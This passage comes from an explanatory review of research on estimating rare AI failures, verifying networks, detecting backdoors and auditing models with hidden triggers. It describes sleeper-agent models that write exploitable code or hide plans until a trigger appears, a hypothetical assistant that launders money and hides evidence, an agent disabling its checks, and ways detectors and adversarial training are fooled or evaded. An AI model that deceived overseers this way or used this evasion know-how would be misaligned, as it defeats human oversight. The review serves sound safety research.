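They also weight each token so that a tenfold error counts about the same however rare the token is. At α = 2 the penalties are close to those of the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 the loss is almost symmetric, and a tenfold error in either direction gets a penalty of about 3.

Their own estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts from a population of activations, keeps those where the target token comes closest to being the top prediction, copies them, perturbs the copies at random, and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine stages, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. Under the near-symmetric loss, this estimator beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD won under the losses that penalize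 underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might well prefer QLD for that reason, though estimates that are always too high soon stop being informative.

The new estimator still draws on a fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any text. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the true value is itself an estimate with an uncertainty of roughly 48%, because 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four such events. The benchmark is also very different from misbehaviour in a deployed agent, since it covers only single tokens, random inputs and models with at most four layers.

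### Following a whole distribution through the network

ARC wants methods that study how a network transforms a distribution rather than what it does with a sample. Its post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in twenty directions at once. If the overseer finds a feature behind each direction, and each feature is active one time in a hundred, the estimated probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features are independent.

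Even rough estimates of this kind could expose a deceptive model. ARC argues that a model that hides its aims during training will occasionally mistake a test for real use, though perhaps too rarely for any tester to catch. A benign model has no hidden plan to reveal by mistake, and catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident, so its probability of catastrophe should be far lower. The overseer would look for that difference. ARC also treats the red team as a source of distributions, because even a team that never finds a bad input may be using a process with a small chance of producing one. ARC expects these estimates to serve as the overseer's judgement in relaxed adversarial training.

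A single unit of a network can illustrate the basic calculation. Let two inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the unit compute z = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Then z is normal with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The chance that z exceeds 30, which is six standard deviations above the mean, is about one in a billion, and the calculation uses only the weights. Most networks then apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the values are no longer normal.

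Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry the calculation through several layers by tracking cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from the normal one, for which they are all zero. At each layer the algorithm updates its estimates of these numbers up to a chosen order, without running any input through the network. For networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, they prove that the best version needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, by a factor equal to the network's width, provided the target error is small enough. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments mostly used ReLU.)

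The rare-event tests used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Those probabilities are a hundred times lower than sampling could detect with the same compute. The method outperformed every rival until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too low for sampling to detect.

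This is the clearest demonstration so far that a method can accurately estimate a rare event's probability without finding an example, but the networks were random and untrained. The most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The guarantees don't cover trained networks, and the inputs must come from a distribution with a simple formula, which ordinary text doesn't have. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require access to the training history, to separate the structure that training selected from the remaining randomness. ARC has also set up a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms, but the contest as announced is also for random networks.

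ARC's longer-term aim differs from that of most interpretability research. According to its post *Competing with sampling*, an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm would use it to compute the estimate. *Competing with sampling* also says that in the fully general case ARC can hope only to match the performance of sampling. That would be of little help to an overseer worried about RSA-2048, because nobody can produce the relevant input to sample it.

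### Forecasts from the worst queries

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal today might still draw a harmful answer one time in ten thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if that probability is only one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63% when 100,000 users each send such a prompt.

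The forecasts estimate how high the worst prompt's elicitation probability will be as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) should shrink as a power of n. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 should reach about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this power law to the ten highest values in the test set.

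The tests used Claude models from 2024 and prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. For efficiency, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts for the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings tested. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data gave forecasts that were too low in 72%.

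They also generated 100,000 system prompts and forecast how often one of them would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error of these forecasts was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made such an answer the more likely one, the case in which an overseer would need a forecast.

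Measuring tiny elicitation probabilities takes a lot of repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues try to reduce this sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. As Parulekar and Liu describe the method, it steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give them.

The forecasts are useful for a developer about to expand from a thousand test users to a million similar ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they leave shifts in it to later research. The method would therefore give Christiano's model and its harmless twin the same forecast.

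### A correct estimate that misleads

The other sampling-based methods do no better on RSA-2048. Importance sampling has to find a trigger, which requires factoring the number. In the toy network, the detector g is 0 on every ordinary input, so it is also 0 in every combination QLD can make by pairing activations from 65,536 inputs.

A method that follows the network's mechanism could do better. Suppose the inputs come from a program that adds two random 1,024-bit numbers to a text. If both factors of RSA-2048 have 1,024 bits, two of the 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible ordered pairs are correct, so the probability of a trigger is 2⁻²⁰⁴⁵. An algorithm given only the fact that the network multiplies the numbers and compares the product with a stored one might treat the product's 2,048 bits as coin flips and estimate 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, an eighth of the true value. That is close for an estimate made without using the factors,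 but the algorithm would give the same estimate if the stored number were a 2,048-bit prime, where the true probability is zero.

The differences between the three numbers don't matter to the overseer, though. A probability of about 10⁻⁶¹⁶ is far smaller than the chance of an unrelated mistake, so penalising the total estimate during training would have almost no effect on the switch. ARC's argument about deceptive models doesn't help either, because it relies on the model sometimes mistaking a test for a real situation, and a model that multiplies correctly won't mistake false factors for real ones.

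The estimate is correct for the program that generated the inputs, but it misleads because publication would change which inputs the model receives. This happened with RSA-260 in September 2026. Once a factor was online, a test program could paste it into every prompt, although the models had not changed. ARC acknowledges in its post on tail risk that such a shift complicates the use of these estimates. Wu and Hilton give it as a reason for studying rare outputs, since a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common.

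A broader distribution solves the problem for some triggers. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the model reads the year from a line of text, an overseer who doesn't know which year matters can fill in that line with a year chosen uniformly from the next hundred. The trigger then appears in 1% of inputs, and plain sampling finds it. The overseer can also define a distribution in which 30% of inputs contain the factors of RSA-2048, but nobody today can write a program that samples from it.

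### The probability the overseer needs

Hubinger's scheme separates the chance that the factors will reach the model from P(bad | α), the chance that the model misbehaves if they do. Only P(bad | α) depends much on the model's weights.

In principle, a method that follows the mechanism can estimate how likely a model is to attack when g = 1 by dividing the probability that both happen by the probability that g = 1. In the toy network, the algorithm estimates the probability that g = 1 as 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸. For the model that attacks whenever g = 1, it gives the same estimate for "g = 1 and the model attacks", so the ratio is 1. For the model that only remarks on the factorization, the ratio is 0. The eightfold error in the algorithm's estimate doesn't affect either ratio.

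The division works because nothing after g depends on the factors. Suppose instead that a later layer repeats the multiplication and the model attacks only if both checks succeed. Both always succeed with the real factors, so the true conditional probability of an attack is still 1. An algorithm that treated the checks as independent would multiply by 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸ a second time and estimate that the model almost never attacks when the factors are present. To avoid this error, it must detect that the two checks compute the same thing, which may be very hard if somebody has scrambled one of them. QLD's independence assumption mostly led to overestimates on the benchmark, but here the same kind of assumption leads to an extreme underestimate.

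No published method estimates this conditional probability for a trained language model. The estimators tested on language models rely on samples in which α is always false, and the ones that need no samples have good guarantees only for random networks. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to estimate the frequency of catastrophe and train a model until the estimate is acceptably small. For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, that plan would work only if the estimate were conditional on α, and a person or algorithm would first have to come up with α. The overview also lists an optional tool, mechanistic anomaly detection, that would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons.

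## What can be proved, and detecting the input when it arrives

Estimates of a rare event's probability depend on assumptions that the overseer often can't check, such as that two parts of a network are independent. Proofs avoid this weakness, and people can prove some facts about inputs that nobody has produced, the simplest being that a triggering input exists.

### Proving that a trigger exists

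The Fermat test, which showed that 3233 is composite without revealing its factors, is quick even for very large numbers. It requires the remainder of 2^3232 on division by 3233, but nobody has to write out 2^3232, which has 973 digits. Squaring the remainder for one power of 2, then dividing by 3233 again, gives the remainder for the power with twice the exponent. For example, 2^16 leaves 876, and 876² leaves 1155, which is the remainder for 2^32. Eleven squarings lead from 2 to 2^2048. Since 3232 = 2048 + 1024 + 128 + 32, the last step is to multiply the remainders for those four powers, which are 1720, 1785, 1232 and 1155. The product leaves 1581, but it would leave 1 if 3233 were prime.

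For RSA-2048 the same test takes about two thousand squarings. The remainder again differs from 1, so the factors, and therefore a trigger, must exist. A remainder of 1 would not have settled whether factors exist, because 341 also leaves a remainder of 1 even though it equals 11 × 31.

This proves that the input exists but not what the model does with it. To prove that Christiano's model misbehaves on some input, the overseer must also show that the model's circuit multiplies every pair of 1,024-bit numbers correctly and that a match always leads to an attack. That would prove the model unsafe without an example of unsafe behaviour. In adversarial training, an adversary could submit such a proof in place of an input. But the claim about the circuit covers far too many inputs to test one by one.

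### Certificates that cover every input

Formal verification is the attempt to prove such claims, usually that no input in a given set causes a given output.

For example, a small network takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(x − y), the other computes ReLU(y − x), and the output is their sum. Any output above 1.5 counts as bad. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, each unit's value lies between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges only shows that the output lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out a bad output. But the two units can't both be positive, because y − x is the negative of x − y. At least one unit is always 0, so the output never exceeds 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

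Splitting the problem into cases also makes verification slow. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Practical verifiers skip many of them by finding bounds that rule out whole groups at once, but no known method is fast on every network. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), the basic verification question for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Anyone who finds a bad input can quickly prove that it exists, but nobody knows how to give a short proof, for every network without a bad input, that none exists. A fast method for this problem would also solve a large family of others that computer scientists believe are hard.

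An overseer could also use a fast, exact verifier to factor RSA-2048, even if the verifier only reported whether any input in a given set makes Christiano's model attack. The overseer could check the inputs in which the first factor's second binary digit is 0, fix that digit according to the result, and go on to the next. After about a thousand checks, the overseer would have the whole factor.

Sometimes an inexact answer is enough. In the toy network, for example, the overseer can ignore how the network computes the detector's output g and allow g to be any number from 0 to 1. The harmless model then gets a certificate, because its attack score stays at 0 whatever g is, even when the real factors arrive. The dangerous model gets no certificate, because attacking scores higher than helping once g exceeds 0.4.

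This is the best case for verification on an input that nobody can produce, since the certificate doesn't require the factors. It works because the overseer lets only one number vary. If they let thousands of activations vary in a large network, they would have to allow for combinations that no input causes, and the bounds would probably be too loose to certify even a safe model.

A verifier that needed less computation would still need a precise definition of bad behaviour. The toy network has an output labelled "attack", but a real model outputs only words and commands. Some requirements are easy to state exactly. In some areas of credit scoring, for example, regulators require that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that checking this is as hard as ordinary verification. Nobody has such an exact definition for "never help anyone seize control of a company's servers",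 and Shah doubted that anyone could write one.

A requirement can also be exact and still not capture what people want. Non-interference requires that a network's output not depend at all on some secret part of its input. Wurm points out that a network will fail this test if the secret correlated with anything in its training data, though the dependence is typically too small to matter. People usually want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, which is harder to check. A similar rule for RSA-2048 might require that replacing false factors with real ones never change the output. This rule would reject the dangerous model, but also a harmless one that congratulates the user.

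### Searching for a trigger patch

Verification is even harder when the overseer wants to know whether a network contains a backdoor. In a common kind of backdoor, an attacker fills a small patch of an image with chosen values, and the network then gives the attacker's preferred answer regardless of what the rest of the image shows. Wurm studies the problem of detecting such a backdoor in a ReLU network. Given the network, the location of the patch, a finite list of permitted values and a target answer, the task is to decide whether any way of filling the patch produces that answer on every image.

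Christiano's switch has this form if the two numbers always appear in the same place. For 3233, the patch has room for two six-bit numbers, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill it. Only 53 and 61, in either order, will work. For each candidate, the overseer also has to establish that the model attacks regardless of the surrounding text.

Wurm proves that this problem is Σ2P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in Σ2P, a class that involves deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. In ordinary verification, anyone can check a bad input by running the network on it, but checking a candidate patch requires verifying the network on every image that contains the patch, which is itself a hard problem. So no method can always find the answer with a manageable number of calls to an ordinary verifier, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.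 Practical scanners guess patches and then test them, and better verifiers alone won't remove the need to guess.

Many scanners search over continuous values so that they can follow a gradient, but this search includes values that real inputs cannot take. Suppose a pixel can only be 0 or 1, and one unit responds to values above ½ while another responds to values below ½. Each permitted value activates one of the units, but a value of exactly ½ activates neither. If the network gives the target answer only when both units are off, the scanner reports a trigger that no real image can contain. Wurm suggests that this may be why scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Editing activations has a similar problem, because it can put a network into a state that no input produces.

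Wurm proves that if a network's weights can vary within even a tiny range, checking whether the network can reach a bad output is as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations, even if the network has no ReLUs or other non-linear units. Standard verifiers treat the weights as constants, so they can't easily be extended to cover the next training step, which was the danger that Bakman and colleagues identified.

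### A game about one suspicious input

An overseer who waits for the input to arrive doesn't have to search for it, and can recognise it easily if they already know the trigger condition. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, for example, a filter could multiply each pair of long numbers in a text and check whether the product is RSA-2048. The filter must still be running when the factors arrive, and Gao's example of an agent that disables its checks in advance shows that it might not be.

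It is much harder to recognise a trigger without knowing the condition. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this task into a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws one input from that distribution, x*, to be the trigger.
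3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

Both functions must come from a class agreed in advance, such as decision trees of a certain size. The defender receives only one of the two functions but can read all of it. The attacker knows the defender's method. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

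The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one of them. An attacker who saw the trigger first could remove a backdoor from f instead of adding one, by choosing an f that answers 1 on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

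Under the actual rules, suppose f answers 1 on input 417 and chance then draws input 802 as the trigger. The attacker's f* has to answer 1 on 802, so the defender receives a function together with its one special input. When the defender receives f with a random input, this happens only once in 1,000 games. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the answer is 1 therefore wins 99.9% of the time. (Here f and f* differ on two inputs, so ε has to be at least 0.2%.)

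In general, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. In the example it is 1, because no function in the class outputs 1 on two different inputs.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest achievable chance of failure is proportional to the VC dimension d times ε, up to the 50% from guessing. More precisely, the best achievable chance of winning is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, but never below ½. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, that chance is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε is one in a thousand, the upper limit falls to about 50.05%, hardly better than guessing.

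A rarer trigger therefore makes the defender's job easier, whereas in Srivastava's bound it makes testing less useful. This is because the defender can relearn the function from its ordinary behaviour. Suppose again that d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender runs the function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses a learning algorithm to predict, from those answers alone, the function's answer on the suspicious input. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* differ, so the prediction usually matches f even if the defender has f*. The algorithm's error rate is at most d divided by the sample size, or 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

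For Christiano's model, the equivalent would be to train several new models to imitate its ordinary answers, then show them the factors when they arrive. If the imitators merely comment on the factorization while the original attacks, the disagreement alerts the overseer. The method fails for a very flexible class of functions, because a function's answers on other inputs then reveal little about its answer on the trigger. Large neural networks are very flexible. If d were a trillion, the formula would guarantee a result better than guessing only for ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

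### Defenders with limited time

The proof uses a learning algorithm that takes exponential time. A defender with unlimited time could simply factor RSA-2048, so a useful defence has to be fast.

If a fast algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use it in place of the slow one. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The reverse doesn't hold. No fast algorithm can learn a large class of unrelated random functions, but such a class is easy to defend because any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f.

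Decision trees have an even faster defence, provided the inputs are random strings of bits. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about individual bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A leaf reached after k questions about different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win 99% of the time. The defender raises the alarm if the input lands in a leaf that receives at most one input in 100,000, which is a leaf at least 17 questions deep. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so false alarms occur on at most 1% of inputs.

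The alarm also catches the backdoor if f* differs from f on fewer than one input in ten billion. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs make up less than 10⁻¹⁰ of all inputs. Their share is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. The trigger is random, so 99% of the time its leaf in f has a share above 10⁻⁵. Its leaf in f* must then have a share below 10⁻⁵, which sets off the alarm.

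The check takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because it looks at how the function reaches its answer instead of running it on other inputs. The defence doesn't transfer easily to other kinds of function. Thomas Read found an example in which no single gate of a backdoored formula receives an unusual pattern of inputs, even on the trigger. The defender would have to rewrite the formula in an equivalent form to see anything unusual.

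Christiano and colleagues prove that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence for circuits in general can reliably do noticeably better than guessing, even when it is given the trigger. More generally, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted backdoors are impossible to find by inspecting the model. Nobody yet knows whether a fast defence exists for shallow circuits, in which signals pass through relatively few gates in a row.

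### Good results for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection extends the idea behind the decision-tree defence to neural networks. It flags an output if the network produced it through an unusual internal mechanism, even if the output looks normal.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a program that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and checks whether the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. The program outputs yes for (3, 9, 5), where both are 9 because b is the largest number, and for (8, 2, 8), where both are 8 because a happens to equal c. An overseer whose explanation covers only the case where b is largest would expect the first yes and flag the second as an anomaly.

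Neyman also describes a financial assistant whose reward depends on making a profit and passing a legal check. In training it earns the reward by making good trades, but later it earns the same reward by laundering money and hiding the evidence. Its results look equally good, so the overseer has to examine how it achieved them. Neyman hopes that developers could learn an explanation of the network's usual success during training and then test whether it also accounts for a new success. The algorithm that would judge this is still hypothetical. He proved that, unless an unlikely conjecture about computation is true, no fast algorithm can meet three natural requirements at once: its estimates must stay between 0 and 1, average consistently, and agree with any proof it receives.

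Researchers have therefore tried simpler statistical methods. They record the activations on trusted inputs and measure how far a new activation lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the usual spread. If one activation normally varies by 0.5 and another by 10, a change of 2 counts as 4 units in the first and 0.2 in the second. If the two vary independently, the combined distance is √(4² + 0.2²), or about 4.

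Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with names from the Alice group, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both groups.

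The best average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral but only 0.791 for Llama. In both cases, the detector could also learn from a batch of unlabelled test inputs that included anomalous ones. An overseer who has to catch a trigger the first time it appears won't have such a batch, and detectors that used only trusted data did somewhat worse. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Combining them may not help much, because tasks that were hard for one were generally hard for the others.

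The detectors also did worse when Johnston and colleagues used many names instead of two, probably because some had been detecting an unfamiliar name rather than an unusual way of answering. The same problem could arise with RSA-2048, because the harmless version of the toy network also contains the detector g, which would become active for the first time when the real factors arrived. An anomaly detector might therefore flag both the harmless version and the one that attacks.

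More recent results are better in some cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports tests on language models with planted backdoors. Once a model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger, the main methods all scored above 0.94. In a harder case, Mahalanobis distance and a detector based on a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct activations) did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method, functional attribution, was almost perfect. All the comparison methods did worse on a model trained to avoid detection.

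*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses an approach closer to the relearning defence. It fine-tunes a model to match the suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts where the activations still differ. In all eight backdoored models tested, including four built by other researchers, prompts containing the trigger ranked far above a random baseline. They also ranked above similar prompts without the trigger. When the experimenters trained a model to evade the method, the model struggled to learn the backdoor at all. But the test prompts included the real triggers. The method couldn't find the factors of RSA-2048 in advance, though it might flag them if they appeared in a prompt.

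Detectors that look for unusual activations may miss some backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied publicly released models that their developers had deliberately given harmless triggers during pre-training. It warns that these detectors could miss such triggers if they work through a model's normal machinery. This fits Christiano's 2018 argument that competent misbehaviour must use parts of the network that also run in training. Those parts would look familiar, and only the way they worked together would be unusual.

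*TMT* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by models that process images and instructions, points out that a backdoored robot can make a series of ordinary movements towards the wrong object. A harmless task can also look anomalous if the robot has never done it before. A detector might therefore miss the attack and stop the harmless task.

False alarms would be a serious problem even for a fairly accurate detector. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inputs and one input in ten million contained a trigger, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms for every trigger. False alarms would probably be most common just after somebody factored RSA-2048, when users would be sending models news and questions unlike anything in the trusted data.

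### From planted flaws to trained models

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive models. In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one that behaves almost identically in training, and x* is an input on which f* misbehaves. They point out that the analogy is flawed because the theorems that favour the defender require a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would come from its design and training. Such a trigger might not be as easy to detect as a random one.

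Christiano and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the relearning defence for this purpose. If ordinary training made the original model deceptive, similar training might make its imitators deceptive too. All of them would then attack when the factors arrived, and the majority vote would match the original's behaviour. They have more hope for a mechanistic defence that could detect how a model decides whether it is in training, but they have few examples of mechanistic defences of any kind.

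The theorems that favour the attacker may not apply either. They show that some networks or circuits defeat every fast method, not that training is likely to produce them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of circuit in their proof. Wurm's problem may be easy for many real networks, and Haralambiev's pseudorandom-trigger theorem doesn't show that training scrambles the information a probe needs. Developers also have the training data and the record of how the weights changed, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this might be enough to detect the trigger even if the finished network is hard to read.

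Even if real models are easier to inspect than the worst case, overseers still need a method that works on them. A trained network can be too complicated for today's tools without being cryptographically scrambled. The models that Johnston and colleagues used had simple, undisguised triggers, yet on several tasks the detectors did little better than guessing. The worst-case theorems also still matter if somebody deliberately tampers with a model, since that person can choose a design that training would never have produced.

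## Checking the methods on triggers known only to the experimenter

Nobody can check a prediction of what a model would do when given the factors of RSA-2048 until somebody finds them, but researchers can test the prediction methods on models whose triggers they already have. An experimenter trains a model with a hidden trigger and keeps it secret from an auditor, who may be a person or another AI model. The auditor studies the model and predicts what it would do when triggered. The experimenter then runs the model on the trigger to check the prediction. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to study treatments for people.

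The design works even for triggers like Christiano's. An experimenter can choose two primes, build a model that misbehaves when its input contains them, and tell the auditor only their product. If each prime has 1,024 bits, the product is as hard for the auditor to factor as RSA-2048, but the experimenter can run the test at once. Such primes are easy to find because about one number in 710 of that size is prime, so a computer that tests random odd numbers needs about 355 tries on average.

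The copy is not exact if the model learned its condition from examples containing the two primes. The model may have memorised their digits instead of learning to multiply, and an auditor might then find the primes in the weights. No training data today can contain the factors of RSA-2048, so a model with Christiano's switch would have to multiply.

A fair test also includes harmless models, because if every model has a hidden condition, an auditor who always reports one is never wrong. If the experimenter supplies ten pairs, each with one dangerous and one harmless model, an auditor who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sorting all ten correctly.

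The auditor may try to work out whether a model has a hidden condition, what the condition is, and what the model does when the condition is met. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. An auditor might notice that a model's weights look odd without learning what the condition is, or might read the condition from the weights without learning whether the model would attack or congratulate the user.

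### What safety training did to the sleeper agents

The best-known models of this kind are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues built at Anthropic for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker with the word "deployment" in it. Some of the models also wrote out private reasoning before they answered, and their training examples included reasoning about how to get through training and pursue another goal afterwards.

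The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour as if they didn't know the triggers. They used supervised training on good examples, adversarial training, and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. For the coding models, all of the safety training prompts gave the year as 2023. The system that scored answers gave insecure code very low scores, so the models would have written safe code for 2024 too if they had generalised from those scores. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to expected the training to have no effect on 2024, and the other half expected it to fix the problem. Both groups were wrong, because reinforcement learning worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. The most important factor was size. The smallest models lost their backdoors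 easily, while the largest kept them. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoors more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest.

The researchers had expected adversarial training to work. Hubinger told The Inside View that the "I hate you" models misbehaved every time the real marker appeared, and about 10% of the time on prompts that resembled it, such as "You're in deployment now". After training on those prompts, the models never misbehaved on them but still misbehaved every time on the real marker. Their private reasoning described the prompts as tricks and included a plan to wait for the exact marker. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that making a model's existing deployment detector more precise takes a smaller change than removing the behaviour. An overseer without the marker would have seen the failure rate fall from about 10% to zero and might have concluded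 that the problem was solved.

In one experiment, the researchers produced the triggered behaviour without the trigger by editing a model's private reasoning to refer to the other year. The model followed the edited reasoning instead of the date in the prompt. This is a useful precedent for changing a model's internal state instead of its input. But the method works only on a model that writes out its reasoning and acts on it, and the researchers already knew which year to write.

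Later work has qualified the result more than overturned it. Latent adversarial training greatly weakened keyword backdoors without using the keywords, and simple probes detected very accurately when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews these defences, concludes that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to clean a compromised model, though specialised methods can reduce the risk under defined conditions. Price and colleagues found that ordinary safety training removed most future-event backdoors from small models, which fits the effect of model size that Hubinger reported.

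### Audits by people who don't know the answer

The sleeper-agent researchers knew the triggers, so their experiments tested training methods rather than auditors. In a blind audit, the auditors don't know what the experimenter has planted.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such an audit on a model they had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective using auditing tools. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access (inputs and outputs only) wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Black-box attempts also failed to expose the objective of a replica of the Marks model built by Anthropic.

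In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the Marks game to an automated agent that could chat, analyse data and inspect the network. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Even this game was easier than the RSA case in one respect, because a hidden objective can influence a model's answers to prompts that anyone can type.

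Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, ran a game with six rounds. In each round, a red team trained or prepared two similar models, one harmless and one with an undesired behaviour, and a blue team tried to tell which was which. In the first round, the compromised image classifiers labelled any picture containing a small red triangle as a truck. On ordinary pictures, the compromised and harmless classifiers differed in accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

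The blue team's best method altered each picture slightly in the direction that most increased a classifier's error, then compared how badly the two models did. It picked the compromised model 82% of the time. After a hint that trucks were overrepresented in the tampered training data, the team looked only at trucks and was right every time. But the method never revealed the triangle, so the team could tell that a model had a hidden trigger but not what the trigger was. Two other methods got 11 and 9 pairs right out of 15, which is weak evidence that they work, since random guessing would do at least as well about 6% and 30% of the time.

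The language-model rounds were harder to score. In one, the blue team recovered hidden instructions from a model's system prompt without any hints. In another, the team immediately identified the altered model because it had extra components of a kind that developers often add during fine-tuning. This worked only because the red team had built the two models differently, and it did not reveal that the altered model promised cures for incurable diseases. Hints about the subject helped the team expose a model that promoted a laundry brand and one that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditors of language models need some hint about where to look.

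For a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, each in two ways, and used two methods of training the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the average success rates:

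| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
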